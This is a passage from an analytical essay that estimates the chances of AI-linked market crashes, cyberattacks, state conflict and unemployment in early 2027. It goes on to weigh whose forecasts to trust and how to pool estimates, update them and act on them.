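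Some employers may also lay people off because they expect savings that AI hasn't yet produced. Freelancers and temporary workers are the most vulnerable, since clients can stop using them with little or no notice.

A market fall could also lead to layoffs. If companies stopped building data centres, construction firms and factories would cut jobs first. Together they added 196,000 jobs in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. Losing all those jobs would raise unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. A much larger rise would require consumers to cut their spending sharply or banks to stop lending, as they did in 2008. A stock market crash doesn't always lead to either. After the October 1987 crash, unemployment fell from 6% to 5.7% by the following March.

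This route is even harder because a crash in February would leave only a few weeks before the March survey, when most companies would still be deciding how to respond.

### An estimate for January to March 2027

The 1.7% chance from Laplace's rule is a reasonable starting point for a one-point rise in unemployment from any cause. Low layoffs and strong economic growth justify lowering it to about 1%. Investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again in December, but higher rates usually take much longer than three months to raise unemployment by a point.

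If such a rise happened, a pandemic, a war or a banking crisis would be a more likely cause than AI. However, an AI bust could set off a banking crisis, and the Federal Reserve has described how such a bust could raise unemployment. There is perhaps a 15% chance that the Fed or the BLS would call AI a main cause of the rise.

| Jobs | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is at least one point higher in March than in December | 0.4% | 1% | 2.5% |
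| The Federal Reserve or the BLS names AI as a main cause, if it is | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| The question resolves "yes" | 0.02% | 0.15% | 0.75% |

The market estimate, a 2.4% chance of a crash that officials blame on AI, provides a rough check. If one in thirty such crashes raised the unemployment rate in the March survey by a percentage point, crashes alone would contribute 0.08%, about half of the central estimate. Hiring freezes and direct replacement of workers would have to account for the rest.

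The BLS will publish the December unemployment rate on 8 January. If it is 4.5% or higher, the year will count as one in which unemployment was already rising. In five of the 20 earlier years like that, the rate rose one percentage point by March, so the chance of such a rise would be closer to 25% than to 1%. Investigators would still have to find that AI was a main cause.

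## Whose short-range forecasts to trust

The central estimates for the four test questions run from 0.1% to 2.4%. Anyone who distrusts them can turn to forecasts from company insiders, experts, superforecasters, prediction markets or, increasingly, AI systems. A good record is a reason to trust a source only if the source earned it on similar questions over a similar length of time.

### Accuracy and the length of the window

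Forecasts generally get less accurate the further ahead they reach. In the 2015 study that found superforecasters' accuracy lasts, they could tell which events would happen and which would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In an earlier study of political experts, Tetlock found that accuracy fell toward chance about five years out.

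One public dataset seems to show the opposite. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* examines 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions and judge the outcomes themselves.

| Time to outcome | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
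| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

The fourth column explains most of this. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a Brier score above zero, and the score is lower when the forecasts are more confident. Someone who always says 80% gets 0.16, and someone who always says 90% gets 0.09. The long-range forecasts on PredictionBook were more confident, probably because the questions were easier, as with predicting that nobody will land on Pluto within ten years. The gap between the actual score and the score a calibrated forecaster would get barely changes with the length of the window.

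Metaculus shows no clear trend either. Among 1,374 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by March 2023, the average Brier score was 0.151, and scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with how long a question ran. But this compares different questions. Within a single question, forecasts usually improve as the deadline approaches, because less can still change. The subject of a question mattered more than how long it ran. On the 33 questions about AI, the average score was 0.230, not much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

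Forecasters on both sites overestimated how often the events they were asked about would happen, and the bias seemed to grow with the length of the window. Neither data set separates weeks from months, so there is little direct evidence on whether a ninety-day forecast is more accurate than a nine-month one on the same subject.

### Why a good score says little about rare events

Suppose one forecaster gives every event on a list of 100 a 1% chance, and another gives every event 0.1%. They disagree tenfold about the risk, yet their Brier scores are almost the same:

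| Events that happen | Always says 1% | Always says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| One | 0.0099 | 0.00998 |

The outcomes themselves are not much more help in distinguishing a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. If the true chance is 0.1% per question, the probability that 100 questions pass with no event is 0.999^100, or 90%. If the true chance is 1%, the probability is 0.99^100, or 37%. A hundred questions with no event therefore favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 independent questions with no event, or more than 80 years of asking a single question every quarter.

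The Brier score makes this worse because it hardly penalises errors in probabilities near zero. Saying 60% for events that happen half the time adds 0.01 to a forecaster's average score, while saying 1% for events that happen one time in a thousand adds only 0.00008. A superforecaster's reputation therefore rests mostly on questions with middling probabilities, and we can't use it to judge whether their 1% should have been 0.1%.

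How the question is asked also matters more for small risks. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds than in percentages. An institute employee, commenting on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said the size of the effect had surprised the team and that low-probability forecasting was "very little studied". He expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, but nobody had tested that. People who say "1%" may just mean "unlikely", so it is worth asking whether they would also say "one in a hundred".

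### People inside the AI companies

Staff at AI companies have seen systems that outsiders will not see for months. They also gain when the public expects rapid progress, since that attracts investors and recruits. Amodei's forecast about code, the best-known dated forecast from an insider, came true late and only in part. A company that faces regulation also has a reason to understate risk, since it benefits from calling its products safe. An admission that goes against a company's interests therefore deserves more weight than a prediction that raises its share price.

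Company leaders' public statements may not match what technical people in the industry think. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes technical staff from the leading AI companies. Heads of those companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but the average panel member gave only a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario for 2030, the one closest to those predictions. Experts from industry didn't differ systematically from the academics and policy specialists. However, the panel gave these answers in 2025, and the industry respondents may not have seen their employers' newest models.

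People who work at AI companies have inside knowledge mostly about what AI systems can do. Working at OpenAI doesn't give someone special knowledge of whether China will recall an ambassador or whether American employers will stop hiring.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence is getting harder to achieve, since language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the report's first draft, under human direction. The report also finds that too few forecasts about AGI have resolved to judge any forecaster's calibration on the subject.

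### Experts and superforecasters

The institute's panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, company staff and policy researchers. The researchers chose them partly because policymakers would be likely to consult such people. Every month, the experts answer questions about AI and write out their reasons. For a quantity such as a test score, they give a middle estimate and the values they think it has a 25% and a 75% chance of staying below. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

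Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A median can hide much of that disagreement. For example, one question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one. The median forecast was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

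It seems to have happened within about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in 88 hours (Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026)). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he worked out with Anthropic's AI over about six weeks. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port reports that several independent mathematicians confirmed it (*Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*). The prizes require publication in a journal and a two-year wait, so nobody has won one for either result.

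If the chance is the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 is only about 6% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top forecasters were no closer in the summer of 2026, when they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the problems that year. One surprise of that size could be bad luck, but the panel's forecasts of task length were also too low, and the institute itself concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

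Superforecasters have done worse than experts on this subject. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of the AI questions ended in results that both groups had thought unlikely:

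| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

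These four results probably all reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Counted as a single test, they favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. That is a reason to listen to experts on AI capability, but a much weaker one than four independent tests would give. If the tests were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

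Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. On green technology, the superforecasters were more accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both green technology and AI, which made their forecasts less accurate on hydrogen but more accurate on AI. Enthusiasm for their field may therefore explain part of the experts' better record on AI.

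People who study forecasting disagree about why good forecasters keep underestimating AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that some think the misses are correlated and amount to one error, which shouldn't be expected to continue. Others think the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI, and that extending a trend works better. The tournament gives the second group some support, because individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. But they also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

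To predict what AI will be able to do by March, it is therefore better to start from the trend line than from a superforecaster's instinct. But the test questions ask about markets, attacks, diplomacy and jobs, where base rates have a much better record. Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions also doesn't show whose view of the larger dangers is right. In the tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 9%, but short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

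The comparison also depends on who stayed in the tournament. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who remained may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks.

### Prediction markets

Traders on a prediction market lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be honest that pundits lack. Prices are hard to beat in markets where many people trade. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four leading AI models, which searched for news and forecast all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market.

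A market on an unusual disaster may attract only a few traders. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the disaster happens, the best offer to buy is 2 cents and the best offer to sell is 9 cents. Someone buys at 9 cents, so the last price implies a 9% chance. Then someone else sells at 2 cents, and the risk appears to have fallen to 2% even though there has been no news. Before quoting a price, it helps to check the gap between the offers and how much money it would take to move them.

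Bets on long shots also tend to be overpriced. The economists Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers found that people who bet on American racehorses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of their money on average, while those who always backed the favourite lost 5.5%. Bettors may overpay for long shots because they enjoy the chance of a large win or because they misjudge small probabilities.

Correcting the error in a prediction market can also be unprofitable. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% within a year, but a contract on it trades at 4 cents. A trader can bet against the event for 96 cents and expect 99 cents back on average, a return of about 3%. If a government bond pays 4%, the trade isn't worth making. Ignoring fees, the price could stay as high as 4.8 cents before anyone had a reason to push it down. For a three-month contract the limit is about 2 cents, so a price of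 2% for an event by the end of March can be consistent with a true chance of 1%. Some markets reduce this problem by paying interest on the money that traders tie up.

### Sentinel

Sentinel, the group whose forecasters gave 14% for a very costly cyberattack, specialises in risks that could develop within days or weeks. rai and NunoSempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, describe how it works. Its software collects posts from X and other sources, and language models sort through them. A cheap model can filter the items before a more expensive one examines the rest. In November 2025, the group employed five part-time forecasters, several of them superforecasters, who assessed the developments that seemed serious and estimated the probability of what might follow. Its weekly newsletter reports the results. About half the forecasters lean left politically and half lean right, which should make the newsletter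 less likely to spread a partisan scare.

The description of these methods does not explain how Sentinel combines the individual answers into one probability. Sentinel has published a Brier score, 0.1777, which is more than most people who issue warnings have done. But rai and NunoSempere admit that it is unclear what to compare the score with, because they don't choose questions by difficulty. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get about the same score if every event had a 23% chance, but a score of 0.18 would be terrible if every event had a 1% chance. We therefore can't learn much from the score about Sentinel's estimates for catastrophes.

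The group has a financial interest too, since it depends on donors who worry about catastrophes. It estimates that with full funding it would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.035 percentage points, a forecast that nobody will be able to score. The group's main advantage is speed, so a reader can use its newsletter to learn that something has happened and then estimate separately what it means.

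### AI forecasting systems

AI systems have become serious forecasters within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests them on events whose outcomes are still unknown when they make their forecasts. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The institute extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026 it announced that several systems had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models and ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.

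Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with few updates, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute has to extrapolate from those old forecasts and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also noted that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so the model may have mostly copied them.

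The pseudonymous blogger Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had improved on those prices. By 11 August the test had covered 527 forecasters, and none reliably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On those questions, the contest may therefore mainly reward forecasters for not making a good, already available estimate worse. Forecasters have no such estimate to copy for a rare event with no active market.

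Metaculus compares AI forecasts with human forecasts made at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, far too little to distinguish from chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 team still beat every individual bot. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

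Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such wins as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. Its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, still no longer thinks human judgement gives people much of an edge, because an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour.

None of these contests tests AI systems mainly on rare disasters. About a year ago, the systems were also significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a crash is if AI revenue disappoints, and Astral Codex Ten reports that experts still rate them below top superforecasters on these. Like people, they have also underestimated AI progress. For the first quarter of 2027, they are probably best used to find base rates and news that a person would miss, with sources attached so that someone can check them.

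Asking several AI systems for a forecast adds less than it seems to. In the World Cup study, the four models picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, so their forecasts together were worth little more than one.

### How to combine forecasts

In the 2022 tournament, the participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But adding more forecasters doesn't always help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while the ten best almost drew. It makes sense to choose good forecasters first and then combine their answers.

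For small probabilities, a reasonable way to do this is to take the *geometric mean of the odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For three forecasters, multiply their odds together, take the cube root, and convert the result back into a probability:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)  
pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃)^(1/3)  
pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

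Suppose three people give a market crash 1%, 4% and 20%. Their odds are 0.0101, 0.0417 and 0.25:

pooled odds = (0.0101 × 0.0417 × 0.25)^(1/3) = 0.047  
pooled probability = 0.047 ÷ 1.047 = 4.5%

The ordinary average is 8.3%, and most of it comes from the 20% forecast. If the lowest forecast were 0.1% instead of 1%, a tenfold drop, the ordinary average would hardly move, but the pooled odds would fall by more than half, to a probability of 2.1%.

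This sensitivity is also the method's main weakness. If one person says 0%, the pooled probability is zero whatever the others say. An overconfident sceptic can distort the result as much as an alarmist distorts an ordinary average, so it is sensible to ask for the reasons behind any extremely low figure and to leave out the figure if no one gives any. Forecasters with better records can also count more than once. If the forecaster who said 20% counts twice, the result rises from 4.5% to 6.7%.

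Pooling assumes that everyone has some useful evidence and nobody has all of it. That assumption fails when one person knows something decisive. Imagine that the forecaster who said 20% works for a lender and has seen that a large data-centre company can't refinance a loan due in February. The other two would probably change their minds if they saw the same documents, so their disagreement is weak evidence against her. If there is a 50% chance that she has read the situation correctly, and the other two together imply about 2%, a better estimate is:

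0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

At 90% confidence in her reading, the estimate would be about 18%, and the group would hardly affect it. She wouldn't deserve that much weight if her reason were that AI is advancing quickly, because the others know that too. Her evidence should also explain why the danger falls within the window, as the loan's due date does.

Secret evidence is hardest to weigh when outsiders can't check any of it. American officials cited intelligence when they correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, and anyone could see the Russian troops on commercial satellite images. They had also cited intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they were wrong about weapons of mass destruction, and United Nations inspectors had searched the country for months without finding stockpiles.

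## Making the forecast, revising it and acting on it

People who hear a warning usually want to know whether anything on that scale will happen soon, whichever route it takes. To answer that, a forecaster has to combine the four central estimates for the first quarter of 2027, which are 2.4% for markets, 0.5% for a cyberattack, 0.1% for states and 0.15% for jobs. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one question resolves "yes" is:

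1 − (0.976 × 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.9985) = 3.1%

That is about one chance in 32.

### How links between the events change the answer

The chance of at least one event depends little on whether the events are linked. If the other three could only happen together with an AI crash, it would be 2.4%, the largest of the four estimates. If no two could happen in the same quarter, it would be their sum, 3.15%. With the same four estimates, any other link would give a chance between those two figures.

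Links between shocks matter far more for the chance of two happening together. If an AI crash and an AI-related jump in unemployment were independent, the chance of both would be 0.0036%, or one in 28,000. But if one AI crash in thirty raises unemployment in time, as the check on the jobs estimate assumed, the chance is 0.08%, or one in 1,250. A bank that could survive either shock but not both should care more about the 0.08% than about the 3.1%.

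A shared trigger can also raise the estimates themselves. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* notes that until recently, most people assumed that higher productivity and lower employment costs would raise a firm's value, even if its staff lost work. The sell-off after Citrini's essay showed that investors could also see such news as a threat to the firm. News of a very capable model could therefore hurt workers and shareholders at the same time.

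A cyberattack could also cause a crash. Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, reported a 1.6% chance of an attack within a year that makes the S&P 500 fall by 27% in ten trading days. If the risk is constant over the year, that is 0.4% a quarter. The market estimate is based on past crashes, none of which began with a cyberattack, so it may omit this risk. Even if officials blamed AI for every such crash, adding this risk would raise the total only from 3.1% to about 3.5%.

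Errors in the individual estimates matter more. In the table below, one estimate at a time goes from its low to its high value while the other three stay at their central values.

| Question | Low and high estimates | Chance of at least one "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | 0.9% to 4.5% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| Cyberattack | 0.1% to 2.4% | 2.7% to 5.0% |
| States | 0.02% to 0.6% | 3.1% to 3.6% |
| Jobs | 0.02% to 0.75% | 3.0% to 3.7% |

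The market estimate affects the total most, and it depends mainly on whether an AI bust is already under way. The central figure assumes a one-in-four chance that it is. The total would be about 6% if a bust were certainly under way and about 2% if it certainly were not. Two people who disagree about the combined forecast should therefore start by comparing their views on AI shares.

The total is 1% if all four estimates are at their low values and 8% if all are at their high values. All four could be wrong in the same direction, because each is based on decades when AI was too weak to cause such disruption. A reasonable range is 1.5% to 6%.

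The chance of at least one of the underlying events (a 20% market fall, a $15 billion cyberattack, a recall or use of force, or a one-point rise in unemployment) from any cause is about 9%. Many people can use this figure because they don't need to know what officials will blame.

### Revising after quiet months

Suppose that a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the view that disruption is imminent, with a 20% chance of it in any month. She gives the other 70% to the view that it is slow, with a 1% chance a month. Six months pass without a shock. To revise her belief, she multiplies each starting figure by the chance of six quiet months if that view is right:

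imminent: 0.30 × 0.80^6 = 0.079  
slow: 0.70 × 0.99^6 = 0.659  
new belief that disruption is imminent: 0.079 ÷ (0.079 + 0.659) = 11%

| Quiet months so far | Belief that disruption is imminent | Forecast for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 26% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 18% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 11% | 3.0% |
| 12 | 3% | 1.6% |

One quiet month is weak evidence about which of these two views is right, so neither side should claim to be vindicated at the end of January, though a quiet year would be almost enough to decide between them.

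We can check the 3.1% forecast with the same numbers. A 1% monthly chance of disruption adds up to 3% over a quarter, while a 20% monthly chance adds up to 49%. The combined forecast is therefore close to that of someone who is sure disruption is slow. A reader who gives the imminent view even a 5% chance should put the chance of disruption during the quarter at about 5%.

A quiet period is weak evidence about a warning when both the people who believe the warning and the people who doubt it expected one. If "imminent" meant a 2% chance of disruption a month instead of 20%, six quiet months would lower someone's belief that disruption is imminent only from 30% to 29%. A quiet 2027 would also be weak evidence against the view that the danger will begin once AI has automated AI research in 2028, because people who hold that view expect 2027 to be quiet.

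A quiet period is also weak evidence against a warning when outsiders might not hear about the event. If a shock had only a 50% chance of becoming public within the six months, the belief would fall to 22% instead of 11%. This matters most for cyberattacks and sabotage between states, and hardly at all for share prices. Quiet months can also mean that precautions worked.

For the very worst outcomes, a month without a catastrophe does little to show whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million. Scoring rules and wagers have a similar problem. Zvi Mowshowitz called them "essentially useless" when he discussed the risk of nuclear war in 2022 in *Ukraine Post #8*. Nobody can collect on a bet that civilisation will end.

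A forecaster can escape this test by moving the deadline. For example, someone might give a 70% chance of disruption within six months in January, then repeat the claim in July and again the following January. If the 70% were right each time, the chance of three half-years in a row without disruption would be 2.7%. But if he treats each claim as new, he never has to lower his confidence. Readers can guard against this by keeping the date of the first claim and counting every month without disruption since then.

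Forecasters can have good reasons to change a date. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and they call such revisions healthy. By late 2026 he again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Someone who follows the evidence will sometimes move a date closer and sometimes further away. If the date only moves later, and only when the deadline is near, the original method was probably biased.

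Forecasters can also overlook their mistakes if they dismiss a miss as bad luck. A forecaster at Samotsvety gave an 81% chance that the US Supreme Court would rule one way, and it ruled the other. In his post-mortem he accepted that 19% events do happen, but warned that if people always used this excuse, "no forecast could ever be wrong". He looked for mistakes and found that he had chosen too broad a base rate.

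### Signs fixed in advance

People easily interpret news to fit what they already believe. If Nvidia's shares fall 10% in January, one person will call it the start of the bust and another will call it a healthy correction. It helps to write down beforehand which news would change each estimate, and by how much. The revised figures in this table are rough judgements, based where possible on the historical rates behind the original estimates.

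| Question | Sign that raises the estimate | Sign that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Markets (2.4%) | The VIX is at 30 or more on the last trading day of December: 8% | The S&P 500 is back above its October record that day: 1.6% |
| Cyberattack (0.5%) | An open model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview appears by 31 January: 1.8% | No such model by 15 February, and no agent-run attack that costs over $100 million: 0.2% |
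| States (0.1%) | Washington or Beijing publicly blames the other's AI system for a death or a blackout: 2.5% | Both confirm that they settled a real incident through their AI channel: 0.05% |
| Jobs (0.15%) | Unemployment for December is 4.5% or more: 4% | Unemployment for February is no higher than for December: under 0.05% |

The jobs estimate could jump the most, because unemployment has often kept rising quickly once it started. Higher benchmark scores aren't on the list because they mostly show how fast a danger is growing and are a poor guide to its level this quarter.

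If a sign would raise an estimate, its absence must lower the estimate slightly. Suppose the VIX has a 5% chance of ending December at 30 or more, which would raise the market estimate from today's 2.4% to 8%. The estimate must then fall to 2.1% if the VIX ends the month below 30, so that the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals 2.4%. A forecaster who plans to raise an estimate on bad news but keep it unchanged otherwise has set it too low to begin with.

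The estimates should also fall as time passes. If January ends with no event and no sign of one, the combined forecast should fall from 3.1% to about 2%, and after a quiet February to about 1%. A slow market decline is an exception, because the question measures the fall from the end of December. If the S&P 500 is already down 12% at the end of February, another 9% fall is enough to meet the threshold.

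Sarma and colleagues suggest similar triggers for governments, which would reassess plans that assume slow progress if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% in August 2026 was about half the second threshold, although the two measures may not match. But the researchers warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. People also dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it.

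That is a good objection to automatic laws, but a weaker one to automatic revisions of a forecast. A number is easy to change, and the forecaster can explain any exception in writing. Committing to a specific action makes sense only if the sign is unmistakable and the action is ready.

### When a precaution is worth its price

A 3% chance can be high enough to justify spending a lot of money, or too low to justify any. The *cost-loss rule* tells people to take a precaution when:

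probability of the harm > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it prevents

Suppose a firm can spend $200,000 on backup systems that would save it $20 million in a major cyberattack. The threshold is $200,000 ÷ $20 million, or 1%. Sentinel's forecasters gave a 14% chance of an attack with more than $15 billion of damage within a year. Assume that such an attack has a 5% chance of hitting this firm. Whether the backups are worth buying then depends on how long they last:

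one quarter: 3.7% × 5% = 0.2%  
five years: 53% × 5% = 2.6%

If the backups protect the firm for only a quarter, it would pay $200,000 to avoid an expected loss of about $37,000. If they protect it for five years, the expected loss avoided is about $530,000. The backups are worth the price if the protection lasts at least about eighteen months.

The firm can justify buying the backups without believing Sentinel's forecast. With a base rate of 1.3% a quarter, which makes no allowance for AI, its five-year risk is still 1.2%, just above the threshold. The decision depends more on the 5% chance that the firm would be hit if the event occurred. A firm for which that chance is only 1% shouldn't buy the backups on either estimate.

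Timing matters much less for lasting precautions. Suppose the five-year chance of an attack is still 53%, but nine-tenths of the cumulative hazard comes in the last two years. The chance that an attack hits the firm next quarter falls from 0.2% to 0.03%, so temporary protection looks even worse. The chance that one hits the firm within five years stays at 2.6%. Two managers who disagree about whether the danger will come in 2027 or 2031 can therefore agree to buy the backups.

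Timing still matters a little. A firm could wait, earn interest on its $200,000 and perhaps buy better equipment later. But it would need to be confident of three quiet years and have enough notice to install the system.

The rule also makes simplifying assumptions. If the backups would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 2%. If losing $20 million would bankrupt the firm, it may sensibly pay more than the expected loss, as people do when they insure their homes. Sarma and colleagues make a related point about governments, which have often made little use of forecasts. Officials can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular policy would lower that chance, so they need a forecast for each option.

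### Hours of life in London

In 2022, a group of forecasters used this type of reasoning for a frightening decision with a deadline of weeks. After Russia invaded Ukraine, some people wondered whether to leave large cities in case of nuclear war. In March, Samotsvety (2022) combined the answers of eight forecasters about London for the following month:

0.067% (NATO and Russia exchange nuclear weapons)  
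× 18% (London is hit, if they do)  
× 25% (a well-informed person fails to leave in time)  
× 78% (someone still there dies)  
= about 24 in a million

The group expressed this as 24 *micromorts*, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone with 50 years left to live has about 438,000 hours, so the risk was equal to losing about 10 hours of life. For most people, the lost work and trouble of leaving the city for a month would have outweighed that, and the group advised against leaving. Individual estimates of the time lost ranged from less than a minute to about two days. A nuclear expert who reviewed the work got a figure about ten times higher, partly because he doubted that people would get out in time.

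By October, Russia was losing ground and its leaders were hinting at using nuclear weapons. In an update, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 5.3% chance that Russia would use one in Ukraine within a month. If that happened, it gave a 2.5% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine in the following month, and if it did spread, a 14% chance that London would be hit within another month. Multiplied together, these give about a 0.02% chance of London being hit. The group estimated that a reader who stayed in London could expect to lose between 2 and 300 hours of life, but thought most people would lose more by leaving.

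It also named the event that should change their minds. Its rule was to leave major cities if anyone used a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for the battlefield, in Ukraine, because this would raise the risk about tenfold. The group's own figures imply an even bigger jump. Applying the March assumptions about escape and survival to each stage gives:

| Situation | Chance that London is hit | Expected hours of life lost by staying |
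|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 0.012% | 10 |
| October 2022 | 0.019% | 16 |
| After a nuclear weapon is used in Ukraine | 0.36% | About 310 |

Someone who would lose two hours a day by living elsewhere would lose 60 hours in a month. That person should stay in the first two situations and leave in the third. A rule like this lets people continue their normal lives without making a new decision after every alarming headline. But the next step might come too fast for people to act on the rule. One of the forecasters thought that if nuclear war spread beyond Ukraine, it would probably happen almost immediately, in which case many people would not have left yet.

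The inputs were very uncertain. Estimates of the chance that London would be hit if nuclear conflict reached NATO ranged from 0.2% to 99.85%. The group's direct estimate of the chance that London would be hit in October was 0.066%. This was more than three times the figure from combining the separate steps, although it covered a shorter period and should have been lower. The forecasters corrected a calculation error the day after they published the update, and two weeks later noted that the estimates seemed out of date.

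The forecasters disagreed about how to judge their own revision. Nuño Sempere thought his estimate had risen so much since March that the earlier one must have made too little allowance for bad news. Others replied that the March figure had covered only one month, and that events might have turned out worse than usual. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in the following year, but the group had given only a 16% chance that it would, so the outcome is little evidence of who was right.

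One forecaster mentioned a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open that forecasts should never go below 5% when a decision depends on one person, because outsiders can't see that person's reasons. The rule would raise the 1% forecast that the United States or China will recall its ambassador or use force to 5%. But if every quarter since 1979 had carried a 5% risk, we would expect about nine such events, and there has been one clear case. The rule makes more sense in an acute crisis, like the one in October 2022, than in an ordinary quarter.

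### False alarms

Anyone who follows the cost-loss rule will act on many false alarms. Of the firms that buy five-year protection because of a 2.6% risk, about 97% will never need it. Buying it was still the right decision, but their managers may be less willing to act on the next warning.

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because the United States issues many of them and about three quarters are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and compared their answers with the actual record of warnings in each person's county. Neither the number of warnings nor the share that were false predicted whether people took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take shelter, perhaps because they paid more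 attention to all warnings. The researchers concluded that worries about complacency "may be overblown".

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) reached a different result in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. They interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did predict how its residents responded. Both studies found that people had a poor idea of the true rate, so it is unclear how the rate could affect their behaviour. Repeated false alarms may make people less responsive without their noticing, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way.

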